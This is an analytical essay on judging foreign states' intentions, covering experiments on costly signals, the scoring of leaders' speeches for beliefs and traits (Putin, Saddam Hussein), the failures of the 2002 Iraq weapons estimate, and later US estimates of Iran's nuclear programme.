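Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested Fearon's two methods on the public and on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both methods led both groups to rate a country as more resolved. The politicians disagreed considerably about how credible the signals were, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this better than their military or political experience did. According to Kertzer's *Resolve in international politics* (2019), the team's experiments on decision-makers used 89 current and former Knesset members, 64 per cent of whom had served on the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee.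 This sample is unusually senior but small. An experiment that splits 89 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore better evidence that signals matter than of the size of their effect.

Kertzer also describes an experiment in which members of the public judged the resolve of countries that differed in several ways, including military strength, what they had at stake and how they had behaved in a previous crisis. People treated greater capability as a sign of greater resolve. The politicians' assessments were very similar to the public's. Inferring resolve from capability is partly reasonable, because a country that expects to win has more reason to fight. But someone who then multiplies capability by intent, as in Singer's formula, will count the same strength twice.

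A survey of a representative sample of Americans bears on Gorbachev's troop cuts. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that people took the mobilisation of even a small part of another country's army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Kim attributes this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Some of the asymmetry may be sensible, because peaceful states seldom mobilise without a reason, while an aggressor can withdraw troops and later send them back. Disbanding the divisions, as Gorbachev promised to do, partly addresses that worry, but the survey mentioned only withdrawal, so it cannot show how much difference disbanding would make.

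Prior beliefs also affect how people interpret a concession. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals from Iran mainly reassured the people who needed reassurance least, so opinions moved further apart. The paper interprets this as motivated scepticism, meaning that people accept evidence that suits their outlook and find reasons to reject the rest.

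Different starting beliefs alone would not have this effect. Suppose a dove thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is peaceful, and a hawk puts it at 20 per cent. If both think a peaceful rival is four times as likely as an aggressor to make a certain concession, then seeing it moves the dove to 94 per cent and the hawk to 50, and the gap between them narrows from 60 points to 44. If the hawk instead thinks an aggressor would be just as likely to make the concession, he stays at 20 per cent and the gap widens to 74 points. He may be looking for an excuse to ignore the concession, or he may have thought carefully about how much an aggressor would lose by making it, and polarised answers alone cannot show which. Asking him beforehand what evidence would change his mind would help, because he could not then adjust the standard to suit the result.

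Senders may also overestimate the effect of their costly signals. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of a costly signal from that of the other messages that normally accompany it. More resolved senders were more willing to pay, as the theory predicts, but receivers largely did not respond to the payments. A government that sends such a signal may believe it has made its intentions clear and then mistake the other side's caution for hostility.

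It is hard to know how far these findings apply to intelligence estimates. Researchers can assign signals at random to isolate the effect of a single one, which historians can rarely do with a real crisis. But most of these surveys measure whether people change their minds, not whether they were right to, because an invented country has no true intentions to compare with the answers. Knesset members also resemble the readers of an estimate more than its authors. Their answers can show how a minister might react to news of a troop withdrawal, but they answer alone and within minutes, while agencies spend weeks on an estimate and have to defend it to colleagues who disagree.

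Real observers can also wait for more evidence. A dissertation on reassurance, *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that the cost of a signal cannot explain why policymakers believe an adversary in some cases and not in others. A survey in which respondents read about one concession and judge it immediately could miss much of what does explain it. After Gorbachev's speech, Western officials had two years to see whether the tanks left, which units went with them and whether new ones took their place.

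## Profiles of foreign leaders at a distance

Kent's analysts misjudged Cuba in 1962 largely because they misread Khrushchev. Governments have long asked psychiatrists and political scientists to study individual foreign leaders. These specialists can rarely examine the leaders in person, so they work "at a distance," using speeches, writings and accounts from people who have met them.

### The operational code

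After the Second World War, American officials wanted help in understanding how the Bolsheviks negotiated. Nathan Leites, of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military, tried to reconstruct the beliefs behind the Bolsheviks' decisions, which he called an operational code. The term now covers any leader's beliefs about politics and how to act in it, inferred from what the leader says and writes. According to *Individual Leaders and the State*, Leites found that members of the Politburo thought the political world was very hostile, feared annihilation, and sought power and control. He also described their rules of action, such as pushing an opponent as far as he would go but retreating before superior force.

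A rule like that describes a conditional intention. An analyst who trusts it can say how Soviet leaders would probably respond to firm resistance, even if he knows nothing about their current plans.

Leites's account was long and hard to apply to anyone else. George's *The "Operational Code"* (1967) restated its themes as ten general questions that every political leader has to answer. *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2017) lists them all. Five are "philosophical" and concern the nature of politics, such as whether political life is essentially harmonious or full of conflict, whether anyone can predict the political future, and how much control a leader can have over events. The other five are "instrumental" and concern how to act, including how to choose goals, how to limit risks and when to move.

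The answers to George's questions can distinguish leaders who otherwise look alike. A Western official in 1988 who feared that Gorbachev was only buying time would have cared most about the question on timing, since a patient aggressor and an impatient one may hold the same view of their enemies. But analysts using George's method had to infer the answers from speeches and biographies, and two analysts could reach different answers about the same leader. George also cautioned that a leader's beliefs are only one of many influences on his decisions.

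### From verbs to scores

To make the answers comparable, Walker, Schafer and Young (1998), in *Systematic procedures for operational code analysis*, developed a scoring method, the Verbs in Context System, and tried it out on President Carter. A coder finds each transitive verb in a speech and notes whether its subject is "self" (the leader or his state) or "other" (anyone else). The coder then records the tense, the target and the topic, and places the verb on a six-point scale:

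| | Cooperative | Conflictual |
|---|---|---|
| Words | support or appeal (+1), promise (+2) | oppose or resist (−1), threaten (−2) |
| Deeds | reward (+3) | punish (−3) |

Dyson and Parent give an example from an early interview with Vladimir Putin: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject is self, the verb describes a punishment and the target is the bandits, so the sentence scores −3.

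The index for the first philosophical question measures how friendly the leader thinks the political world is:

friendliness = share of cooperative verbs about others − share of conflictual verbs about others

If a leader describes others as cooperative 60 times and as hostile 40 times, the score is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, on a scale from −1 to +1. The same calculation for verbs about himself and his state shows whether he favours cooperation or conflict. The third index, for control, divides the number of those verbs by the total number of verbs. If this leader uses 50 verbs about himself and his state, he scores 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Researchers call these three indices the master beliefs.

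Other indices are less intuitive. The optimism index averages the intensity of the verbs about others and divides by 3. If the 60 cooperative verbs were all mild expressions of support (+1) and the 40 hostile ones were all punishments (−3), the average would be −0.6 and the score −0.20. The leader would then count as a pessimist despite seeing the world as fairly friendly.

The index for belief in chance is 1 minus the product of the control score and a score for how predictable others are. The predictability score is higher when others' actions fall into fewer of the six categories. The same 100 verbs give a predictability score of about 0.42 and a belief in chance of about 0.86, even if the leader has never mentioned luck. In Dyson and Parent's data, the chance scores for Putin, mainstream leaders and "rogue" leaders all lie between 0.94 and 0.98, so the index hardly distinguishes them.

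Even the friendliness score reflects a leader's circumstances as well as their beliefs. A leader whose country is under attack will use many hostile verbs just to describe what is happening.

### Leadership traits

Margaret Hermann's leadership trait analysis also relies on word counts, but it is meant to measure a leader's style more than his political beliefs. It scores seven traits: need for power, belief in one's ability to control events, conceptual complexity, self-confidence, concern with tasks over relationships, distrust, and bias towards one's own group. A leader scores high on complexity if he often uses words like "possibility" and "approximately," and low if he prefers "certainly" and "absolutely."

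A leader's combination of scores places him in one of eight styles. The software package leadeR, which does this automatically, classifies a leader as respecting constraints if he scores below 0.50 on need for power and below 0.44 on belief in control, and as challenging them otherwise. Suppose a leader is closed to new information, focused on problems, and scores 0.43 on belief in control. The package labels him "directive" if his need for power is 0.49 and "expansionistic" if it is 0.51. An official who saw only the labels would think these were very different men. The package can also estimate the uncertainty of each score, which an analyst should report with the label.

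### Clinical profiles for governments

Psychiatrists had been writing another kind of profile since the war. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer studied Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, a forerunner of the CIA. He drew on published sources and interviews with people who had known Hitler, and listed the ways Hitler's career might end. He thought suicide the most plausible, and Hitler killed himself in April 1945. Langer deserves credit for making the forecast two years ahead, but someone who knew that Hitler had threatened suicide before could have made it without Langer's theories about his childhood.

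The psychiatrist Jerrold Post later founded and directed a CIA centre for such work. Its best-known success came in September 1978, when President Carter brought the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, to Camp David. The agency's profiles contrasted Sadat's concern with his place in history with Begin's attention to detail and exact wording. Carter later praised the profiles. He kept the two men apart for most of the thirteen days, negotiating with each separately, and they reached an agreement. It is hard to know how much the profiles contributed, because Carter had already met both leaders and saw them quarrel in the first few days. Advising him on how to handle two men who had agreed to talk was also easier than forecasting whether one of them would attack.

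After leaving government, Post profiled Saddam Hussein with the historian Amatzia Baram. *Saddam is Iraq* (Post and Baram, 2002) traces Saddam's character to his earliest years. His father died before his birth, his mother did not want to see him, and his stepfather reportedly abused him. Post and Baram argued that this left a "wounded self," which he covered with dreams of glory that his uncle encouraged. But they rejected the popular view that he was mad. They called him "a judicious political calculator," dangerous but not irrational, and warned that officials who thought him mad would wrongly assume they could not predict him.

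That warning was useful, and Post and Baram could support it from his record without the account of his infancy. In 1975, for example, he gave Iran part of a disputed waterway so that it would stop supplying a Kurdish rebellion.

The profile's account of how Saddam responds to pressure is harder to use. According to the profile, he struggles harder when he first meets resistance, but can reverse course if events show that he has miscalculated. Both claims may be true. He gave way in 1975, and in 1991 he kept his forces in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove them out. But an analyst could cite the profile to explain either result, so neither is good evidence for it. To make a forecast, the analyst would have to say beforehand how much pressure would convince Saddam that he had miscalculated. How Saddam saw his position in 2002 became an important question for the estimate of Iraq's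 weapons.

### Human and machine coders

The scoring methods should at least give the same result whoever applies them. Early researchers coded by hand and had to check that their coders agreed. Most now use a program called Profiler Plus, which codes a text the same way every time. This removes disagreement between coders, and Dyson and Parent say it eliminates concerns about human judgment. But if the program miscodes a verb, it will repeat the error in every speech.

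Even random coding errors distort the scores. If a coder, human or machine, mistakes 15 per cent of cooperative verbs for hostile ones and 15 per cent of hostile verbs for cooperative ones, the leader with 60 cooperative and 40 hostile verbs will appear to have about 57 and 43. His score will fall from +0.20 to +0.14. Such errors pull every leader's score towards zero, making friendly and hostile leaders look more alike than they are.

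Language models may interpret context better than rule-based programs. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) gave models an adapted version of the training material used for human coders, and they graded leaders' speeches for populism about as accurately as experts. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) found that different models produce nearly the same estimates of policy positions. That agreement is reassuring, though models trained on similar text could share a mistake.

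Neither study scored operational codes. The closest task is in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026). Models had to identify who did what to whom in a sentence, decide whether it was a word or a deed and whether it was cooperative or hostile, and then choose a label. These are nearly the steps of the Verbs in Context System. Given 15 possible labels and relevant definitions and examples, four models scored between 0.55 and 0.67 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on another data set with only two categories. The models were small and already dated, so newer ones may do better. The results still suggest that a simple index of cooperation against conflict is safer than one that depends on telling a threat from a protest.

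### Speechwriters and lies

A speechwriter may have chosen the verbs in a leader's speech, and researchers disagree about how to handle this. Kesgin and McCormick (2025) report in *Introducing the American Women Political Leaders' Operational Codes Dataset* that most operational code studies use prepared speeches, on the argument that these give more insight into a leader's beliefs than spontaneous remarks do. Hermann prefers interviews, where leaders have to find their own words. Terkulova (2023), in *Leadership style and foreign policy*, accordingly judged Putin's conceptual complexity from his answers to direct questions, while Dyson and Parent combined speeches and interviews. A profile should report scores from speeches and interviews separately, so that readers can see whether the choice of source affects the results.

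Who wrote a speech matters less when forecasting what a government will do, because a leader usually approves a major speech and has to deal with its consequences. Deception is a more serious problem. Researchers can rarely compare a leader's public statements with his private ones, but Saddam Hussein recorded thousands of his meetings and telephone calls, and American forces captured the recordings after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

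One study compared 330,000 words he spoke in public with 58,000 from the private transcripts, using two operational code indices and two of Hermann's traits. It covered his general outlook and his views of the United States, Iran and Israel, giving 16 pairs of scores. In 13 pairs, his public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. He was as hostile in private as in public, and the main difference was that his private reasoning was more complex.

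The comparison of Saddam Hussein's public speech with tapes of his private conversations is the best evidence that public speech can reveal private belief, but he was an easy case. He seldom pretended to be friendly, so the tapes show that a dictator who sounds hostile may mean it. Analysts more often need to know whether a leader who sounds peaceful is sincere. Saddam also made the United States sound slightly more hostile, and Iraq slightly less so, in public than in private.

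A leader can also mislead without disguising his whole outlook. If he lies about one operation, an index based on a million words will barely change, so an analyst can learn very little about that operation from it.

### Putin before and after 2022

Dyson and Parent collected 1,057,709 words that Putin spoke on 13 foreign policy topics from 2000 to 2016. His average friendliness score was 0.48, the same as that of 11 mainstream leaders and far above the 0.15 of five leaders of rogue states. He sounded much more hostile when he spoke about terrorism. He scored 0.34 for control, compared with 0.26 for the mainstream group. Dyson and Parent connect this higher score with a fear of disorder.

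Whether a leader's score looks unusual can depend on who is in the comparison group. Kesgin and McCormick complain that researchers have seldom said whom these groups include, and that the groups are overwhelmingly male. When they scored speeches by American women politicians, the women's control scores were consistently higher than those of the existing groups.

Dyson and Parent then tested whether Putin had a long-standing strategy against the West. If he did, they expected to find hostility towards NATO and the United States before he intervened in Ukraine in 2014. His score for the United States, the European Union and NATO fell only after the intervention, from an average of 0.54 before 2014 to 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. They concluded that he was an opportunist who used NATO's expansion to justify himself afterwards.

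The finding is evidence against the view that Putin was a strategist who announced his aims, but a strategist who wanted surprise would also have sounded friendly until he acted. The average may also hide individual speeches, such as his 2007 Munich speech attacking American power. Whichever reading is right, an analyst watching the scores early in 2014 would have had no warning.

After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Thiers, in *The psychology of war*, compared Putin's scores from two speeches on Ukraine that February with his scores for 2000 to 2016. In the speeches, Putin described a much more hostile world than before, seemed to feel less in control of events and favoured conflict over cooperation. Thiers concludes that a change in Putin's beliefs helps explain the decision to invade.

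Putin's two speeches about Ukraine in February 2022 are weak evidence that his beliefs changed that winter. A leader who is about to start a war has to justify it, and he will use hostile verbs whether his beliefs changed recently or ten years earlier. Two speeches about Ukraine would also probably sound harsher than 16 years of speeches on subjects from China to Iran. Thiers argues that the February speeches are valuable because Putin revealed his true intentions in them after months of official denials. If so, his earlier public statements concealed those intentions, as critics of profiling leaders from their speeches had feared.

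The earlier profile would not have helped much either. Dyson and Parent expected Putin to turn to violence when disorder threatened him, as it did after the fall of Ukraine's president in 2014, but nothing comparable had happened in Kyiv in early 2022. They had also warned that an opportunist is hard to predict without knowing the circumstances he thinks he faces.

Explaining a decision after the fact is much easier than forecasting it. RUSI's *Bringing the Leader Back In* criticises commentators for often using "leader psychology" as a catch-all explanation for behaviour that seems illogical, and recommends using the established methods more precisely. Precise scoring is not enough, however, if the researcher already knows that a war followed. In a fairer test, researchers would score each speech as it appears, decide in advance how large a hostile shift counts as a warning, and count both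 the attacks that came without a warning and the warnings that no attack followed. Schafer and Lambert's *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)* provides speech-by-speech scores from more than 54 million words, so researchers could begin with past leaders, provided that they set the threshold on one group and tested it on another.

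## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In 2002, Post and Baram described Saddam Hussein as calculating rather than mad. That year, the United States was considering an invasion to disarm him, and American intelligence agencies had to estimate which weapons he had. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes until senators asked for one that September. They finished it within weeks.

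The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was mainly about capability, and most of it was wrong. Official inquiries later traced much of the error to assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions.

### What the estimate claimed

In the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and that, in the view of most of them, it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a team working under the CIA, searched the country for the weapons. It reported in the autumn of 2004. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, then compared the estimate with the findings in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*:

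| | Estimate, October 2002 | Confidence | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile plants to make more | High that it had weapons | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991; no evidence of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tons | High that it had weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of new production |

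The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with ranges beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. It agreed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but thought the evidence showed at most a limited effort. It refused to predict when a programme it had not detected would be complete. The Department of Energy disputed one important piece of nuclear evidence but accepted the conclusion. No agency recorded a dissent on whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons.

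The agencies had very little direct evidence of Iraq's weapons, so they inferred the rest from what they believed Saddam wanted. A reader could easily have thought the estimate kept its guesses about intent separate from firmer knowledge of capability, because the agencies reported low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use his weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

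### The surprise of 1991

That belief followed two earlier underestimates. In November 1990, shortly before the first war with Iraq, the agencies had detected no coordinated nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. Inspectors later found a large programme that had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. The agencies had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later declared that it had made 30,165 litres.

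Iraq deceived UN inspectors for years. It admitted the full extent of its biological programme only after 1995, when inspectors confronted it with evidence and Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. The inspectors left in 1998. In 2002 some analysts feared that they were about to underestimate Iraq's weapons programmes again, as they had in 1990.

Before the Cuban missile crisis, and again in 1990, analysts took too much comfort from a lack of evidence. The WMD Commission found that by 2002 some analysts were instead treating a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

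### The aluminium tubes

In 1997 the agencies judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but could not tell whether those years had already begun. As late as December 2000 they saw no major steps towards rebuilding the programme. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes.

The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. Everyone agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to see them as evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

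The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were also a poor choice for centrifuges, because a machine built from them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the enriching capacity of the prototype Iraq built before the 1991 war. The size of the order was another reason for doubt. Making one bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 such machines, but Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

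Iraq had a rocket programme that might order the tubes whether or not it also had a nuclear programme. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rocket programme had a 50 per cent chance of ordering them, and that a centrifuge programme, if one existed, had an independent 10 per cent chance. The chance of seeing an order would be 50 per cent without a centrifuge programme and 55 per cent with one. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so an analyst who began at even odds should have moved to about a 52 per cent probability that a centrifuge programme existed. The estimate said that most agencies considered the tubes and other purchases "compelling evidence" of a nuclear programme.

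Analysts who already believed in the programme interpreted other details to fit that belief. The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a tube made to looser specifications. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which the agency called a cover story. Iraq could have been expected to say this whether or not it was true, so the explanation should have counted for almost nothing as evidence either way.

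Some of the evidence was odd. Iraq demanded more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need, yet just before the war it accepted cruder ones made in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to engineers who tightened the specifications to impress a demanding boss or avoid blame. American analysts could hardly have known that, but they did have access to the rocket's dimensions, which the Department of Energy had published within the government in August 2001.

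The department then weakened its dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. It agreed partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which were based on forged documents. One document gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, 7 July 2000, although 7 July was a Friday that year.

### The mobile laboratories

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies said that Iraq had biological weapons, after years of saying only that it could have them. The change came largely from a single source, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed almost 100 of his reports to the United States between January 2000 and September 2001 but would not let the CIA question him.

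The estimate cited several sources for the plants, three of whom had supplied only one report each. One of the three was a known fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning about him but had not withdrawn his report, so it remained in circulation. Another took back his story after the war.

The hundred reports all came from one man, so they could not corroborate one another. Their detail did not show that he was honest, because an imaginative chemical engineer could have invented it. CIA analysts checked whether the plants he described would work, and contractors found that the design was feasible. This showed that Iraq could have built such plants, but not that it had. The estimate called him "credible," by which the analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible. Most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

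Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers took in and out of one site. Analysts discounted this evidence, suggesting that the wall might be a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive the satellites. When nobody could find the plants, a CIA memorandum said that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspection body, "indicate they are well hidden." Team B had reasoned similarly about a missing submarine detector.

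A CIA division chief later said that in the autumn of 2002 a representative of the foreign intelligence service had told him Curveball might be inventing his reports. Senior CIA officials said they did not remember hearing these doubts. The doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the claim about mobile plants to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Curveball claimed to have been at a plant in 1998 when an accident killed 12 people, but travel records obtained after the war showed that he was abroad at the time.

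### Tanker trucks and mapping software

The chemical judgment depended heavily on a type of tanker truck that Iraq had used to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. From March 2002, analysts saw more of these trucks at ammunition depots. They inferred first that the trucks were carrying or supporting chemical weapons, then that there were so many trucks that the army must already have the weapons, and finally that Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

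Each step depended on the one before, and the first was the weakest because the same trucks could supply water or fight fires. If an analyst gives each of the three steps an 80 per cent chance of being right, assuming the previous one is, the conclusion has only a 51 per cent chance. The WMD Commission used the term "layering" for this practice of building one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward.

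Even the apparent increase in truck traffic may have come from more frequent photography. That March, the United States had begun taking many more photographs of suspected weapons sites, including a depot that became central to the case. If a tanker stands at a depot one day in ten, ten photographs taken on random days will show it about once, and thirty will show it about three times. Some analysts did not know that the sites were being photographed more often.

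Analysts also layered judgments about one kind of weapon on judgments about another. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons had come from the confidence about biological ones, so Curveball's story supported both. The estimate of the chemical stockpile grew in a similar way. In 1999 the agencies had estimated that Iraq held 10 to 100 tons and could make another 200 from chemicals it had not accounted for. In 2002 they made 100 tons the minimum and wrote that Iraq had probably added much of the stockpile in the past year.

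In the case of Iraq's small unmanned aircraft, analysts separated capability from intent only after the estimate appeared. Iraq had tried to buy mapping software covering the United States for use with these aircraft, and the agencies wrote that this "strongly suggest[ed]" Iraq was looking into using them against American targets. By January 2003 the agencies had decided that the software could make such an attack possible but did not necessarily show that Iraq planned one. Iraqi officials later said the software had come in a package with the autopilots. The director of Air Force intelligence had dissented in October 2002, writing that the aircraft were probably for reconnaissance, although they were inherently capable of delivering chemical or biological agents.

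### What the inquiries concluded

In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active and growing programmes, which it called groupthink. Like the later commission, it criticised the layering of one judgment on another. It also found that the agencies had not used their own methods for challenging assumptions, such as assigning a team to argue the opposite case. A Team B made up of people who doubted that Iraq had the weapons might have been useful in 2002, but the officials who would have had to appoint it had little doubt themselves.

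A British review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported the same month that the 1991 underestimate had influenced later assessments, so that worst-case estimates risked losing their caveats and becoming the accepted view. It also criticised the government for publishing a dossier on Iraq's weapons that did not make clear how limited the intelligence was.

Washington's public version also omitted caveats. The classified estimate said "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, but CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) said "Baghdad hides large portions," which made an inference read like an observation.

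The Silberman-Robb commission told the president in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments," as the Arms Control Association recounts. The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons, but thought analysts had let that hypothesis become a presumption, until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have them.

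The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the report itself describes, some 200 pages in, two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball. At least one of them raised those doubts after the invasion, so the episode is better evidence of how the CIA treated bad news than of how it wrote the estimate. Stronger evidence of pressure comes from the Energy Department's own analyst, who admitted that his department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. He denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree, but it may have feared standing alone even without an order.

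### Jervis's defence of the inference

Robert Jervis studied the failure for the CIA and later published his analysis in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He thought the inquiries had made the error look easier to avoid than it was. Saddam had built these weapons before and had used chemical weapons. He had also lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors, even though this cost Iraq an enormous amount of oil revenue. The simplest explanation was that he had something to hide. Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have reversed their conclusion.

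The calculation depends on how likely Saddam was to behave the same way without weapons. Suppose an analyst begins at even odds and thinks Saddam would be 90 per cent likely to obstruct inspectors if he had weapons and 15 per cent likely if he had none. The obstruction then raises the probability of weapons to 86 per cent. If the analyst puts the second figure at 45 per cent, because Saddam might also obstruct inspectors out of pride or fear of revealing weakness to Iran, the probability rises only to 67 per cent. The analyst could still conclude that Saddam probably had weapons, but not with "high confidence".

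Jervis blamed the analysts' overconfidence and their failure to tell readers how much the estimate depended on one premise about Saddam. They presented the tubes, trucks and informants as if each independently confirmed that Iraq had the weapons, although they had found each convincing partly because they already believed it did. Saying so would have let readers see that most of the case would fail if the premise was wrong.

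His defence is most convincing for the general suspicion that Iraq still had banned weapons. Even the WMD Commission called the belief that Iraq retained a chemical capability "in many ways, the only sensible conclusion, given the evidence." The defence is less convincing for the aluminium tubes, because the agencies could have compared them with the rocket whatever they thought of Saddam.

### What Saddam wanted

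The analysts were partly right about Saddam's wishes. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, he wanted to end UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterward. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) quotes the group's explanation that he thought such weapons had saved his regime several times, notably by halting Iranian ground attacks in the 1980s.

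Saddam intended to rearm once sanctions ended, but he was not doing so. After an unexpectedly intrusive inspection in June 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical stockpile, and it did not resume production because discovery would have prolonged the sanctions. The agencies had come close to this view in 1997, when they judged that Iraq would probably wait to resume making biological agents until sanctions ended or the inspectors' presence shrank. When the inspectors left in 1998, the second of these conditions seemed to have been met, but Saddam was still waiting for sanctions to end.

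After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States became much less willing to tolerate the risk that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons. He "did not immediately understand this," according to the Iraq Survey Group's report, as quoted in The Independent.

Saddam Hussein's reasons for behaving so suspiciously are less certain. In an FBI interview in June 2004, he said that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. This suggests a deliberate bluff. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used captured Iraqi records, argued in 2020 that much of the obstruction occurred because Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past lies would bring more punishment, and because they struggled to make their own officials cooperate fully with inspectors. The two accounts are compatible, though Saddam,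 who was a prisoner when he gave his, had reason to present confusion as strategy.

The evidence for Saddam Hussein's long-term aims is also incomplete. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, warned that nobody should expect "much of an audit trail." He relied partly on interrogations. Only a handful of advisers knew about some of the decisions to destroy weapons. Several Iraqi generals believed that a plan to use chemical weapons existed, although they had no knowledge of it, so a spy among them might have sincerely confirmed the American estimate.

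### The 2007 estimate of Iran

The agencies had a chance to treat capability and intent differently when they assessed Iran. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In December 2007 they published the main findings of another estimate, which judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. They also had high confidence that Iran could eventually build a bomb if it decided to, but said they did not know whether it intended to.

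Iran had thousands of working centrifuges, while Iraq's supposed centrifuges in 2002 did not exist. Yet the agencies did not infer from Iran's centrifuges that it had decided to build a bomb. Newspapers reported that the agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officials, so better information may explain the change as much as better reasoning.

Critics objected to the estimate's definition of a weapons programme. A footnote limited the term to weapon design and secret uranium work, leaving out the declared enrichment that Iran was still expanding. Enriching the uranium is usually the slowest part of building a first bomb, so a reader who saw only that the programme had stopped could have been badly misled. The estimate did say that any decision to stop was reversible.

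### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. In June, shortly before American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants, President Trump said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to having a bomb. US intelligence agencies then thought Iran could build one in about three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*.

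Both could be true, because the months would begin only when Iran decided to build a bomb. A government might still act on capability alone if it doubted that it would detect the decision in time. Suppose it puts the chance that Iran will decide in the next year at 10 per cent, and the chance of detecting that decision in time at 70 per cent. The chance that Iran decides and the government fails to detect it in time is then 3 per cent. An official may find that risk intolerable, but he should not describe it as evidence that Iran has decided.

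The bombing lengthened the estimated time to between nine months and a year. Early in 2026, according to TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat*, American and Israeli intelligence had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or taken concrete steps towards a warhead. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In May the estimate had not changed, partly because the new attacks had concentrated on conventional forces. Inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

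Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had argued for the danger on other grounds. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) quotes him telling Congress to assume the higher end of a bomb's lethal potential and to consider "the radical nature of this regime and the likelihood of them to use it." His argument resembles Singer's product of capability and intent, but it does not address whether Iran had decided to build the bomb, a question the agencies had kept separate.

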